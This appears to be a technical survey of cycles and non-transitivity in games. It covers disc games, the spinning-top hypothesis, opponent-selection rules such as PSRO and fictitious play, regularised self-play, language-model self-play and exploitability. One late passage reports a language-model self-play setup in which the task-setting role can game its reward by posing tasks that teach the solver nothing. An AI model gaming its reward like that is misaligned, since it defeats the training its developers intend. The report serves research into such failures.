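Whether the disc game looks cyclic depends on which players are in it. Bertrand and colleagues prove that if the centre of the disc lies inside the convex hull of the players' points, one cycle runs through all the players, and if it lies outside, there are no cycles. So adding one player can create a cycle in a group that had a strict order of strength. Balduzzi and colleagues make the same point with rock and paper, since anyone who had seen only those two moves would conclude that paper is simply better. Bertrand and colleagues also show that any table of win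 rates, once converted to log-odds, is a sum of disc games, at most one of which is transitive.

### The spinning-top hypothesis

Most games that people play are partly transitive and partly cyclic. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that these games share the shape of a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the amount of cycling among strategies of about the same skill. The shape is narrow at the top because the best strategies differ little in style, and narrow at the bottom because few strategies lose to everyone. It is wide in the middle, where many styles counter one another.

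Czarnecki and colleagues start from what keeps people interested in a game. Players want to get better with practice, which requires a strong transitive part. They also want a variety of styles with different strengths and weaknesses, and this variety produces cycles. The researchers suppose that it matters less as players improve, until skill almost entirely decides who wins.

### Cycles of astronomical length

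The wide middle is the best-supported part of the proposal. Czarnecki and colleagues call a game n-bit communicative if each player can send the other n bits of information through its moves while a win and a loss are both still possible. One bit is a choice between two alternatives. They prove that for any table of wins, draws and losses among 2ⁿ strategies (rounded down to a whole number), such a game has strategies that produce it. The table can be a cycle through all 2ⁿ strategies, so the game contains a cycle at least that long.

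The proof constructs the strategies directly. Each strategy has an identification number, which it encodes in its opening moves. After the opening, each player uses the two numbers to look up in the table who is supposed to win. Both then play the rest of the game to reach that result.

In Go, Black and White can each fill their own half of the 19×19 board, leaving the centre point empty. Each half has 180 points, which a player can fill in 180 × 179 × … × 1 possible orders, so the choice of order can encode more than 1,000 bits. Black then either resigns or plays on the centre point, depending on a table of which strategies beat which. Go therefore contains cycles of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, a number with more than 300 digits. Using the same method, Czarnecki and colleagues calculate 5.58 bits for tic-tac-toe, which gives cycles of 47 strategies. For ten minutes of StarCraft or Dota, they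 calculate at least 36,000 bits, assuming that a player sends one bit with each of 60 actions per second.

These are minimum lengths. Rock-paper-scissors has a cycle of three but is 0-bit communicative, since its only move decides the game.

The strategies in the Go proof play Go very badly. They spend 180 moves filling half the board in a prearranged order, and a beginner who ignored the code would probably beat them. The theorem proves that enormous cycles exist, and the cycles it constructs are among weak strategies. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not prove the spinning-top shape, so the narrow top remains a hypothesis.

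In games such as chess and Go, where both players see everything and chance plays no part, a strategy that plays perfectly with both colours never loses a two-game match. It therefore cannot belong to a cycle, since every member of a cycle loses to another. Strategies that are very strong but imperfect can still form cycles. For example, suppose three copies of a strong Go program are arranged in a circle. Each copy opens with its own harmless pattern of moves and resigns when it sees the next copy's pattern. The three copies form a cycle, yet each would still beat ordinary opponents about as often as the original program did. This example is contrived, as are the strategies in the theorem, but the rules of Go allow it.

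Czarnecki and colleagues found some narrowing in tic-tac-toe without relying on a sample of strategies. They recalculated the minimum cycle length for players who search a given number of moves ahead, and it fell rapidly as the search got deeper.

### Layers and the size of a population

If games have this shape, it affects how many opponents a learner needs. Czarnecki and colleagues first consider an idealised version called the layered game, in which every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so cycles occur only within a layer. From bottom to top, the layers get larger and then smaller.

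Czarnecki and colleagues consider a training program that keeps a population of fixed size and repeatedly replaces one member with a new strategy that beats every current member. They prove that once the population has reached a layer above the widest one, this process reaches the top if the population is at least as large as the highest layer it has reached. If the whole population is still below the widest layer, it must be at least as large as that layer.

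Suppose a layer consists of rock, paper and scissors. With a population of one, paper can replace rock, scissors can replace paper, and rock can replace scissors, in an endless cycle. With a population of all three hands, no hand beats every member, so a replacement that does must come from a higher layer. (A population of two would also work here, but the theorem has to cover every possible layer.) Since the layers near the top are small, a learner that starts from strong play, for example by imitating human experts, should need fewer opponents than one that starts from random moves.

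The theorem assumes that the program can always find a strategy that beats the whole population, which may be the hardest part. A designer also can't measure how large a layer is without searching the entire game. The next section describes how designers choose a population in practice.

### Tests on nine games

Real strategies don't fall into neat layers, so Czarnecki and colleagues devised an approximate method, Nash clustering. Given a payoff matrix, it finds a Nash equilibrium and puts the strategies that the equilibrium uses into the first cluster. It then repeats the process with the remaining strategies. If one strategy beats all the others, the first cluster has a single member, while rock, paper and scissors form a cluster of three. The size of a cluster indicates how much cycling there is at that level.

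They applied the method to Hex on a 3×3 board, Go and Quoridor (a game of racing and building walls) on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, Connect Four, tic-tac-toe, a reversed tic-tac-toe in which completing a line loses, and StarCraft II. Even tic-tac-toe has about 10⁵⁶⁷ strategies, so they had to work with a sample. For each board game, they generated 2,000 players from standard search programs, varying how far the programs searched and their random seeds. Some players tried to lose. After they removed players with identical results, about 1,000 per game remained. For StarCraft II, they used results among 900 agents from the training of DeepMind's AlphaStar.

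In all nine games, the clusters were largest at middling strength and smaller towards both ends. Two games from game theory textbooks behaved differently. In Blotto, where players secretly divide their forces among several battlefields, the clusters kept growing as strength increased, because a strong player has to randomise over more and more arrangements. Kuhn poker, a simplified form of poker, showed a similar pattern. Competitive games therefore don't all have smaller clusters at high strength, and Czarnecki and colleagues claim this pattern only for games that people play for enjoyment.

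They also simulated learning by repeatedly replacing the oldest member of a population with the weakest available strategy that beat the population on average. Small populations kept cycling through strategies, but nearly all populations above a critical size converged on the strongest ones. No population size was large enough for convergence in the disc game, while a single agent was enough in a game generated from Elo ratings.

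The sampling method weakens the evidence for a narrow top. The random seed affects a search program's play only where the search doesn't reach the end of the game. Tic-tac-toe lasts at most nine moves, so the 50 versions that search nine moves ahead all play the same way, and removing duplicates leaves only one. The top is bound to be narrow if the strongest players in the sample are copies of each other. In a game as large as full-size Go, no program searches to the end, and strong programs can have different weaknesses.

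Czarnecki and colleagues themselves point out a different problem with the StarCraft II data. Each AlphaStar agent learned to beat earlier ones, but the earliest agents never had a chance to learn a defence against later ones. This creates a narrow bottom even though no agent was trying to lose, so the shape may reflect AlphaStar's training more than StarCraft II itself.

A wide middle can even arise by chance. Czarnecki and colleagues generated games by giving each strategy a random strength from a bell curve and adding a random adjustment for each pairing. These games had the same spinning-top shape. Most strategies had middling strength, so most of the cycles formed among them.

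### Cycles among human players

In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) looked for cycles in human games, so their test does not depend on artificial players. They used databases of more than a billion games from Lichess and the Free Internet Chess Server, sampling 120,000 Lichess games from each month. They grouped players into narrow ranges of Elo rating and built a payoff matrix from the average results between ranges, counting games with both colours. They measured cycling by the size of the Nash clusters and by the number of three-way cycles passing through each range. Both measures peaked at ratings of about 1300 to 1700 in every year they examined and fell on either side.

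Most players on these sites have ratings in that same region. Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that cycles may be one reason players get stuck there, since improving requires learning to deal with many different styles.

However, the method Sanjaya and colleagues used cannot settle whether the top is narrow. Each "strategy" is the average of everyone in a rating range, so a cycle among three players with similar ratings would not show up. When the data contained no games between two ranges, they filled the gap with the result predicted by Elo ratings, and such predictions cannot form cycles. These gaps are most likely at very high and very low ratings, where there are few players, so the method may have produced some of the narrowing they found.

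Bertrand and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing individual players and leaving gaps in the data unfilled. They took 4.7 million Lichess games in which one player was rated at least 2400 and the other at least 2200. Among pairs who had met more than 80 times, the largest component of the results was fully transitive. StarCraft II tournament results were less transitive, even for pairs who had met more than 200 times. This is better evidence that cycles are weak among strong human chess players, but it covers only the largest component, and people who play each other more than 80 times may not be typical.

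### Cycles among strong programs

Strong human players have learned from the same books and games, and opponents have spent years exploiting their weaknesses. A program trained by self-play has played only against versions of itself, so even if cycles are rare among the strongest human players, they are not necessarily rare among the strongest programs.

There is some direct evidence of cycles between programs. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* cites earlier work that found them among Go programs. *JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) compared three successive checkpoints from an AlphaZero-style training run on xiangqi, or Chinese chess. It reports a cycle in which each checkpoint beat one of the others, with win rates of 62%, 54% and 63%. With as few as 100 games per pair, however, the random error is about five percentage points, so the 54% could easily come from an even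 match, in which case there would be no cycle. Li and colleagues also found the spinning-top shape in more than 10,000 human xiangqi games, but they filled gaps in the data with Elo predictions, as Sanjaya and colleagues did, and had far less data to start with.

Of these samples, only the StarCraft II agents included players trained specifically to beat the strongest ones. Researchers have since trained such adversaries for Go, as a later section describes. Some of them beat superhuman programs but lose to human amateurs, whom the superhuman programs beat easily, so there is a cycle that includes the strongest players.

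## What each rule for choosing opponents optimises

In a game with cycles, opponents affect what an agent learns to do, so a designer needs a rule for choosing them. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a procedure that includes several well-known rules as special cases. PSRO keeps a pool of frozen policies and gives each one a probability. It trains a new policy to do as well as possible against that mixture, adds the result to the pool, recalculates the probabilities and repeats. An "oracle" is any method of finding a best response, which is what the training step does. Most of the rules below differ only in the probabilities, which are the opponent distribution μ.

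### A fixed opponent

The simplest rule is to keep the same opponent throughout training. If the learner's algorithm can solve one-player problems, the learner finds a best response to that opponent. In a transitive or monotonic game, that response is also the best policy against everyone else, but in other games it may be useless against them.

### The latest version of the learner

In pure self-play, the opponent is always the newest policy. If each new policy is a full best response to the one before, self-play in rock-paper-scissors cycles forever through rock, paper and scissors. Smaller updates don't necessarily stop the cycling, as the disc game showed. Zhong and colleagues found that the two policies also oscillated without settling in matching pennies, where two players each show heads or tails and one of them wins if the coins match.

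This problem doesn't arise in transitive and monotonic games. Zhong and colleagues mention that it also doesn't arise when each player's reward is a strictly concave function of its own policy, so that a blend of two policies always earns more than the average of what the two earn separately. Rock-paper-scissors doesn't qualify, because a blend of two hands earns exactly that average.

Hidden information and simultaneous moves make cycling more likely, because playing well under these conditions usually requires randomness. As Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, some learning algorithms can represent only deterministic policies, and in rock-paper-scissors any such policy loses every round to some opponent. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of moves directly, can represent the equilibrium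 but generally circle it, move away from it or behave chaotically.

### An equal mixture of all past versions

George Brown proposed a remedy in 1951. In his procedure, fictitious play, each new policy is a best response to an equal mixture of all the previous ones. After n rounds, the effective objective is

J(π) = (1/n) · Σ u(π, π_k), summed over k = 1, …, n

The table shows four rounds of rock-paper-scissors, starting from a pool that contains only rock. The middle columns give each hand's average reward against the pool.

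| Round | Pool | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Policy added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 rock | 0 | +1 | −1 | Paper |
| **2** | 1 rock, 1 paper | −1/2 | +1/2 | 0 | Paper |
| **3** | 1 rock, 2 paper | −2/3 | +1/3 | +1/3 | Scissors (tied with paper) |
| **4** | 1 rock, 2 paper, 1 scissors | −1/4 | 0 | +1/4 | Scissors |

The best response earns 1 in the first round, then 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, so the mixture becomes harder to beat. But if paper had won the tie in round 3, the best response's payoff would have risen to 1/2 in round 4. Julia Robinson proved, also in 1951, that however ties are broken, the mixture approaches an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies.

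Real games have too many strategies for a program to compute an exact best response. Fictitious self-play, which Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver introduced in 2015, uses reinforcement learning to approximate the best response. It also trains a second policy to imitate the learner's past behaviour, which approximates the mixture of its past strategies.

A looser version, common in practice, pairs the learner with a randomly chosen earlier checkpoint in each game, as OpenAI did with its wrestling robots. Zhong and colleagues note its resemblance to fictitious play. But the learner makes small updates instead of computing a full best response each time, so Robinson's theorem doesn't apply.

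### The equilibrium of the pool

Fictitious play gives a weak early policy the same weight as any other. Double oracle, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum published in 2003, instead weights the pool's members by a Nash equilibrium of the payoff matrix between them. It then adds a best response to that mixture to the pool, and stops when no policy beats the mixture.

Starting from rock, double oracle first adds paper. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium of this two-member pool is to play paper every time, and the best response is scissors. Once all three hands are in the pool, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No hand earns more than 0 against this mixture, so the algorithm stops there, whereas fictitious play only approaches it.

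Double oracle stops when no policy in the whole game beats the mixture, so the final mixture is an equilibrium of the whole game and not just of the pool. Each round before that adds a new policy, so the algorithm must eventually stop if the game is finite. PSRO with equilibrium weights is a version of double oracle that uses reinforcement learning instead of computing exact best responses, and estimates the payoff matrix from simulated games.

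"Eventually" can be a long time. McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Play PSRO*, describe a larger version of rock-paper-scissors, in which each strategy beats one neighbour, loses to the other and ties with the rest. If the number of strategies is odd, the only equilibrium plays all of them equally, so the pool must contain every one before the algorithm can stop. (Their own example has six strategies. With an even number, an equal mixture of every second strategy is also an equilibrium, so the algorithm may stop slightly sooner.)

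Stopping the algorithm early is also risky, because the pool's equilibrium accounts only for opponents already in the pool and can become easier to beat from one round to the next. McAleer and colleagues therefore train the mixture's weights against an opponent that is learning to beat the mixture. They also add a randomised policy in each round, since one randomised policy can replace many deterministic ones. In small games, including a simplified poker, this produced mixtures that were much harder to beat than those of standard PSRO.

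### Opponents the learner already beats

Balduzzi and colleagues point out a different limitation, which is that training stops expanding the pool once it contains an equilibrium of the whole game, because no agent can beat that equilibrium. In the disc game, three agents evenly spaced around the centre are enough, because an equal mixture of them gets the same results as the centre. This mixture cannot lose on average, but agents further out would win by more against a weak opponent, and training never adds them to the pool.

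Their alternative is the rectified Nash response. Each agent with positive probability in the pool's equilibrium trains only against the opponents it beats or ties with, weighted by their equilibrium probabilities. This is meant to build up each agent's strengths and leave other members of the pool to cover its weaknesses. In the disc game, it pushes agents outwards. Training agents against the opponents that beat them would pull them inwards and make them more alike, because a rock agent becomes more like scissors as it learns to do better against paper.

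Balduzzi and colleagues tested the rule on Blotto and a related game called Differentiable Lotto. In Blotto, each player distributes ten coins over three areas. The player with more coins in an area wins it, and the player who wins more areas wins the game. To compare two pools, they had every member of one play every member of the other and calculated the equilibrium result. The rectified rule did best in both games over a wide range of amounts of computation. Equal weights and equilibrium weights performed similarly, and self-play came last.

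Self-play did worse partly because the comparison matched its single final agent against whole pools. When Balduzzi and colleagues treated all of its past versions as a pool, self-play still came last in Lotto, though by less, and in Blotto it slightly outperformed weighting opponents equally or by the equilibrium.

Balduzzi and colleagues warn that the rectified rule can fill the pool with narrow specialists, each with a trick that works against only one opponent. The rule can also miss the equilibrium, as *Pipeline PSRO* (2020) proves with a counterexample. Suppose rock-paper-scissors has a fourth option, Z, that earns 0.1 against each of the three hands. Because Z beats every other option, always playing Z is the only equilibrium. Starting from a pool of rock, paper and scissors, double oracle adds Z immediately, because Z earns 0.1 against an equal mixture of the three while each hand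 earns 0. Under the rectified rule, however, rock trains only against rock and scissors. Against an equal mixture of those two, rock earns 0.5 and Z earns 0.1, so rock doesn't change. Paper and scissors don't change either, for the same reason, so Z never enters the pool.

*Pipeline PSRO* also reports that the rectified rule rarely converged in games with random payoffs. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) found that the rule stalled early in Kuhn poker, a game with three cards and at most one bet per player, and didn't make the pool's behaviour more varied. Balduzzi and colleagues designed the rule for symmetric games, and Kuhn poker isn't symmetric because one player acts first.

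### The average policy and the last one

The guarantee for fictitious play covers the average of all the policies, but not the newest policy alone. To play this average, a program picks one past policy at random before each game and uses it throughout. After the four rounds above, the best response to the five-member pool earns 1/5, but the newest policy always plays scissors, so it loses every game to rock.

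Keeping thousands of networks is inconvenient, so most systems deploy only the last one. Researchers have therefore looked for training methods whose last policy approaches an equilibrium. Most of these methods add a term to the effective objective that penalises moving away from a reference policy.

The disc game shows why the penalty helps. Each self-play update turned the agent around the centre and moved it 0.5% further out. If the program also moves the agent 1% of the way towards the centre after every update, the agent's distance from the centre is multiplied by about 1.005 × 0.99 = 0.995 each time. The agent therefore spirals in to the centre, which is the one policy that no opponent can beat.

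In a real game, the designer doesn't know where the equilibrium is. A pull towards the wrong point still stops the circling, but the agent settles off-centre, about 0.1 away for a 1% pull towards (1, 0). To correct this, the designer can weaken the pull over time, but must then shrink the updates too, because a pull below about 0.5% would not offset the outward drift from updates at their original size. Alternatively, the designer can move the reference point to where the agent settled and continue training. The agent then settles about 0.01 from the centre, and each further move brings it about ten times closer.

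Magnetic mirror descent, or MMD, uses a fixed reference. In the form that Rudolph and colleagues give, the new policy is the π that maximises

E[q(a)] − α · KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) · KL(π, π_old)

Here q(a) is the value of action a against the current opponent, and the first term is its average when π chooses the actions. KL measures how much two policies differ. The second term pulls π towards a reference policy ρ, often one that chooses at random, with strength α. The third term keeps π close to its previous version, and a smaller η means smaller steps. If α stays constant, MMD approaches an equilibrium of the game with the α penalty included, which generally differs from an equilibrium of the original game.

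*A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) proves a related result for a policy-gradient method in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information. It shows that the best policy found so far gets arbitrarily close to the penalised equilibrium. This is weaker than a guarantee for the last policy, because someone still has to identify the best one.

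### Regularised self-play in Stratego

Regularised Nash dynamics, or R-NaD, periodically replaces its reference with a copy of the current policy, as in the second solution above. DeepMind used it to train DeepNash, a program for Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and an opponent learns what a piece is only when it fights. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) quotes the former world champion Vincent de Boer as saying that he had never before seen a program come close to beating an experienced human. According to Zhang and colleagues, DeepNash reached third place among human players on the online platform Gravon.

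A later program, Ataraxos, went well beyond this level. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, trained it against its current self, or versions very close to it, without a pool or policy averaging. A penalty pushed its moves towards random choice. The penalty and the updates both started large and shrank together during training. When the researchers reduced the penalty too quickly, the program improved fast at first, but its play then lost its randomness, it stopped improving, and it often became easy to exploit.

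Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1 against Pim Niemeijer, who has won more major Stratego titles than anyone else. Niemeijer could look for weaknesses throughout the three-week match, knowing that the program would not adapt to him. Training cost a few thousand dollars and used about a thirtieth as many self-play games as DeepNash needed. Ataraxos also searches ahead before each move, so not all of its strength comes from the trained policy.

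Even simpler self-play has worked in Generals.io, a real-time strategy game in which players cannot see most of the map. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) used an ordinary policy-gradient method with rewards only for winning and losing. After a week of training on four GPUs, their agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

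They recommend playing with a moving average of the network's weights over recent updates, which was consistently stronger than the latest weights. Sokota and colleagues found that, on average, such networks played as well as or better than those with the latest weights, and varied less between training runs. Robinson's theorem does not apply to a network with averaged weights, because its policy is not the average policy of fictitious play.

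### Measurements on small games

In small poker games, a computer can calculate a policy's exploitability exactly. Exploitability is roughly how much a perfect opponent would win against the policy, and a later section defines it fully. *GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) compares several rules on Kuhn poker and on Leduc poker, a somewhat larger game with 288 decision situations. Savcı's own method, also called GARIP, uses the running average of the agent's past policies as its reference. The table gives the exploitability of each method's average policy, where lower is better and 0 is an equilibrium.

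| Method | Kuhn poker | Leduc poker |
|---|---|---|
| **Fictitious play, exact best responses** | 0.043 | not reported |
| **GARIP** | 0.076 | 0.074 |
| **R-NaD** | 0.301 | 0.227 |
| **Self-play without a reference** | 0.373 | 0.741 |
| **MMD** | 0.538 | 0.552 |

Fictitious play did best in Kuhn poker, but it had exact best responses, which aren't available in large games. The results also compare default settings. Savcı did not tune R-NaD on either poker game and expects that tuning it would close much of the gap. MMD kept a constant pull towards a fixed reference, so it could approach only the penalised equilibrium. The figures describe average policies, so they don't show how exploitable each method's last policy was.

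Savcı did measure last policies in simpler games. In rock-paper-scissors, self-play without a reference had an exploitability of 1.999, out of a maximum of 2 because Savcı adds a best response's gains in both seats. MMD scored 0.0000 because its reference, an equal mixture of the three hands, happened to be the equilibrium. In random 10×10 games, where MMD's reference was not the equilibrium, MMD scored 0.121, R-NaD 0.094 and GARIP 0.003.

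An exact calculation isn't feasible for board games, so Savcı froze each trained agent and trained a new opponent to beat it. The table shows how often each new opponent won.

| Game | GARIP | R-NaD | MMD | Latest self, no reference | Average past opponent, no reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Connect Four** | 43% | 44% | 76% | 79% | 86% |
| **Othello** | 55% | 67% | 92% | 94% | 86% |
| **Animal Shogi** | 43% | 52% | 87% | 25% | 58% |

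The last column is the closest to fictitious play, but its updates are small and only the final policy was tested. Playing against an average opponent gave no consistent advantage over playing against the agent's own latest version. In Animal Shogi, a small relative of chess, plain self-play produced the hardest agent to beat. That agent became steadily harder to exploit during training, with no sign of cycling, and it beat the GARIP and R-NaD agents directly. A penalty that prevents cycling can make an agent weaker when training would not cycle without it.

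A moving reference can also become outdated. In another of Savcı's games, R-NaD failed in 10 of 40 training runs when it replaced its reference every 200 updates and in none when it replaced it every 100. GARIP had no failures at its default setting but failed when its average changed too slowly. Across all the settings Savcı tried, the two methods' failure rates were statistically indistinguishable.

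Rudolph and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with 7,000 training runs on five games, each with millions of decision situations. The games were a version of Liar's Dice and four variants of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. The researchers tried 50 settings for each method in each game, then retrained the best five with new random seeds. They tested R-NaD and three methods based respectively on fictitious play, double oracle (PSRO) and counterfactual regret minimisation, the standard technique for solving poker. None of the four outperformed three general-purpose policy-gradient methods in self-play, one of which was MMD.

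MMD did poorly in Savcı's poker tests but was among the best here. A likely reason is that Savcı used default settings instead of tuning them. All three "general-purpose" methods are still regularised, since they limit the size of each update and reward randomness. Rudolph and colleagues suspect that earlier comparisons gave such methods too small a reward for randomness.

Rudolph and colleagues include two people who helped develop MMD, and they acknowledge that readers should scrutinise how they tuned the competing methods. They tested only the original versions of PSRO and of the method based on fictitious play, although dozens of variants exist. Four of the five games are rather similar, and preliminary experiments suggested that all the methods would have kept improving with longer training. The results are good evidence that well-tuned self-play can cope with hidden information at this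 scale, but they don't establish that opponent pools are unnecessary in larger games.

### Language models that play games

Language models can also learn from self-play. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained small open models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. One model played both sides, wrote out its reasoning before each move, and was rewarded only for the result of the game. The goal was to improve the model's general reasoning, so the researchers tested it on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and other subjects. Qwen3-4B-Base's average score rose from 34.0% to 44.5%.

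They also trained models against three fixed opponents: a player that moved at random and two other language models, Mistral-Small-3 and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite. Performance collapsed with the random opponent. With the other two, it improved at first and then levelled off below self-play results. Against Gemini, the learner's win rate rose from 0% at step 16 to 37.5% at step 128 and 62.5% at step 384. The self-play learner, by contrast, won between 50% and 52% of games against its own version from 16 steps earlier.

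Liu, Yu and colleagues interpret the rising win rate as exploitation of a static opponent and the steady one as continued learning. The win rates alone can't show this, because a learner improving in general would also win more often against Gemini, and a self-play score stays near 50% whether or not the learner improves, as an earlier section explained. The difference in performance on benchmarks and games outside training is stronger evidence.

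Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, change the objective as well. Their concern is that a model can win with rules of thumb such as "King beats Queen", which are no use outside the game. GPT-4 therefore grades the reasoning in each game, and the training signal becomes

A · φ + 0.2 · ψ

where A is how much better the result was than the average for that game and seat. The grade φ, from 0 to 1, measures how abstract the reasoning is, and ψ, from −1 to 1, measures whether it develops over the game. A win with φ = 0 counts for nothing beyond the ψ term. Both sides can earn a high ψ in the same game, so the training objective is no longer zero-sum even though the games are.

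On AMC-23, a set of competition mathematics problems, the STRATAGEM model scored 60%, compared with 50% for the untrained model and 45% for a SPIRAL model that Feng and colleagues trained themselves. But Liu, Yu and colleagues reported 61.6% for their own SPIRAL model on the same benchmark, so STRATAGEM's advantage over SPIRAL may depend on how each group trained and tested its models. Removing ψ lowered scores on eight of nine benchmarks. On AIME24, another mathematics competition, the score fell by 6.7 percentage points, equivalent to two of its 30 problems.

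### Where the guarantees lapse

The theorems for fictitious play and double oracle assume exact best responses, but reinforcement learning finds only approximate ones. If each search comes within ε of the best possible result, a perfect opponent could still win up to ε against the mixture when double oracle stops because its search has found nothing better. With neural networks, nobody knows how large ε is. In Savcı's tests on 11×11 Hex, newly trained opponents beat the agents from every method in 89% to 96% of games, so all the methods had ended far from an equilibrium.

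With three or more players, even an exact equilibrium offers less protection than in a two-player zero-sum game, because opponents can join forces. Suppose three players each show heads or tails, and if one differs from the other two, that player pays each of them 1. If all three choose at random, they are in equilibrium and each earns 0 on average. But if two of them agree to show heads every time, the third, still choosing at random, differs half the time and loses 1 per round on average.

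Sokota and colleagues applied their method to *dou dizhu*, a card game in which two players cooperate against a third, and beat the strongest earlier programs. The result shows that self-play can work well with three players, but the two-player guarantee still doesn't apply.

Games that aren't zero-sum can have several equilibria, and strategies from different equilibria may not work together. For example, two drivers are safe if both keep left or both keep right, but not if each learned a different convention. Fictitious play may also fail to converge in games that aren't zero-sum, as Lloyd Shapley showed with a two-player example in 1964.

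Some self-play systems for language models have this structure, because one role (the challenger) sets tasks and the other (the solver) attempts them. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) analyses a system in which the challenger's reward rises as the solver succeeds less often, but becomes negative if the solver never succeeds. The solver makes eight attempts at each task. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, all eight fail about 66% of the time, but if the chance is 30%, all eight fail only about 6% of the time. The challenger therefore does best by aiming for a particular success rate that is low but not too close to zero. The paper shows that a sufficiently capable challenger can achieve this with tasks that teach the solver nothing useful, and progress then stops. It recommends tying the tasks closely to real material and limiting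 the amount of self-play.

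## Strength, exploitability and the ability to exploit others

A designer who wants an agent to win against opponents in general may want it to earn a high average reward against some population of players, to be unbeatable, or to win as much as possible from weak players. An agent can have any one of these properties without the other two.

A rock-paper-scissors player who always shows paper wins every round against someone who always shows rock, but loses every round to someone who always shows scissors and averages zero against an equal random mixture of the three hands. Playing that mixture is safe because it averages zero against every opponent, but for the same reason it can't take advantage of a weak one.

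An agent can have a high average win rate without beating weak players especially often. Suppose that, in a population of 90 strong players and 10 beginners, agent C wins 60% of its games against everyone, while agent D wins half its games against the strong players and every game against the beginners. C's average is 60% and D's is 55%, although D does much better against beginners. C may also have a weakness that none of these 100 players knows about, so its high average doesn't make it safe against a new opponent.

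### Measuring exploitability

The exploitability of a policy π is the most that any opponent can win against it on average, beyond what that opponent would earn if both sides played perfectly:

exploitability(π) = max u(σ, π) − v, with the maximum over all opponents σ

Here v is the value of the game to the opponent, meaning the opponent's average reward when both sides play perfectly. In a symmetric game such as rock-paper-scissors, v is 0. The example player from the first section shows rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The best response is always to show paper, which wins 0.25 per round on average, so the player's exploitability is 0.25. Exploitability is 1 for a player who always shows rock and 0 for one who shows each hand a third of the time.

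The value v matters when one seat is better than the other. In Kuhn poker, the player who acts first loses 1/18 of a chip per hand even under perfect play. If a first player loses 0.10 chips per hand to a best response, about 0.056 of that comes from the seat, and the player's exploitability is only about 0.044. For agents that play both seats, Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Exploitability*, average the exploitability over the seats. (Savcı's figures in the previous section add the two seats together, so they are twice as large.)

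### What safety costs against weak players

To win on average against a player who always shows rock, an agent must stop showing the three moves with equal probability, which makes it exploitable. Suppose the agent shows rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. Its average payoff per round against the rock player is p − s. An opponent who always shows scissors would earn p − r against the agent, and one who always shows paper would earn r − s. These add up to p − s, so at least one is at least (p − s)/2. Winning an average of g per round from the rock player therefore requires an exploitability of at least g/2.

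Playing paper two thirds of the time and rock one third reaches this limit. It wins 0.67 per round from the rock player and has an exploitability of 0.33. Always playing paper wins another 0.33 per round but adds 0.67 to the exploitability.

In many games an equilibrium player profits from an opponent's mistakes, but by less than it could. In Kuhn poker, each player puts one chip in the pot and draws a card from a deck of one jack, one queen and one king. A player may then bet one more chip, which the other must match or fold. Against an opponent who never bets and always folds to a bet, betting every time wins one chip per hand. A player following one of the game's equilibria bets every king, a third of the jacks and no queens when nobody has bet yet. Against this opponent, that player on average wins one chip with a king, breaks even with a queen and loses a third of a chip with a jack.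 That comes to (1 + 0 − ⅓)/3 = 2/9 of a chip per hand, less than a quarter of what betting every time wins.

In *Simplex Neural Population Learning*, Liu, Lanctot and colleagues (2022) describe the equilibrium as a safe objective that assumes perfect opponents. They point out that real opponents often play far from perfectly, because they lack practice or the game is too complex, so an agent that plays the equilibrium can win much less against them than it could.

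### Searching for weaknesses in large games

Calculating a policy's exploitability means finding an exact best response to it. With the policy fixed, a computer can work backwards from the end of the game and pick the best action at each decision, but in the worst case it has to go through every possible line of play. Researchers have done this for two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes and roughly 10¹⁴ decision points. The no-limit version has around 10¹⁶⁰ and Go about 10¹⁷⁰, too many for an exact calculation.

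In such games, researchers freeze the agent and train a new one to beat it, as Savcı did for Connect Four and Othello. The new agent approximates a best response. An exact best response would do at least as well, so the new agent's winnings minus v give a lower bound on exploitability. A large win proves that the frozen agent has a weakness. If the new agent does poorly, the frozen agent may be sound, or the search for a weakness may have been too short or badly designed.

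Timbers and colleagues developed a general method that combines reinforcement learning with tree search, which examines possible continuations before choosing a move. On the frozen agent's turns, the search looks up what that agent's policy would do. In games with hidden cards, it also uses the policy to calculate how likely each possible hand is, given the agent's actions so far. They tested the method on versions of the card game Goofspiel and the pursuit game Scotland Yard that were small enough to calculate an exact best response. Against rough approximations of an equilibrium, the method won between 94.9% and 99.9% of what the exact best response would have won.

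Results in a larger game depended heavily on the search. An older, poker-specific method had won 0.52 or 0.76 big blinds per hand against Slumbot, a strong no-limit hold'em program, depending on which bet sizes the method considered. (The big blind is a compulsory bet used as the unit of stakes.) Timbers and colleagues won 1.26 against a reconstruction of Slumbot. But when researchers had forced the older method to check or call until the third betting round, it won about 4 big blinds per hand. A player who folded every hand would lose only 0.75. Removing options cannot improve an exact best response, so the unrestricted searches must have missed most of the weakness.

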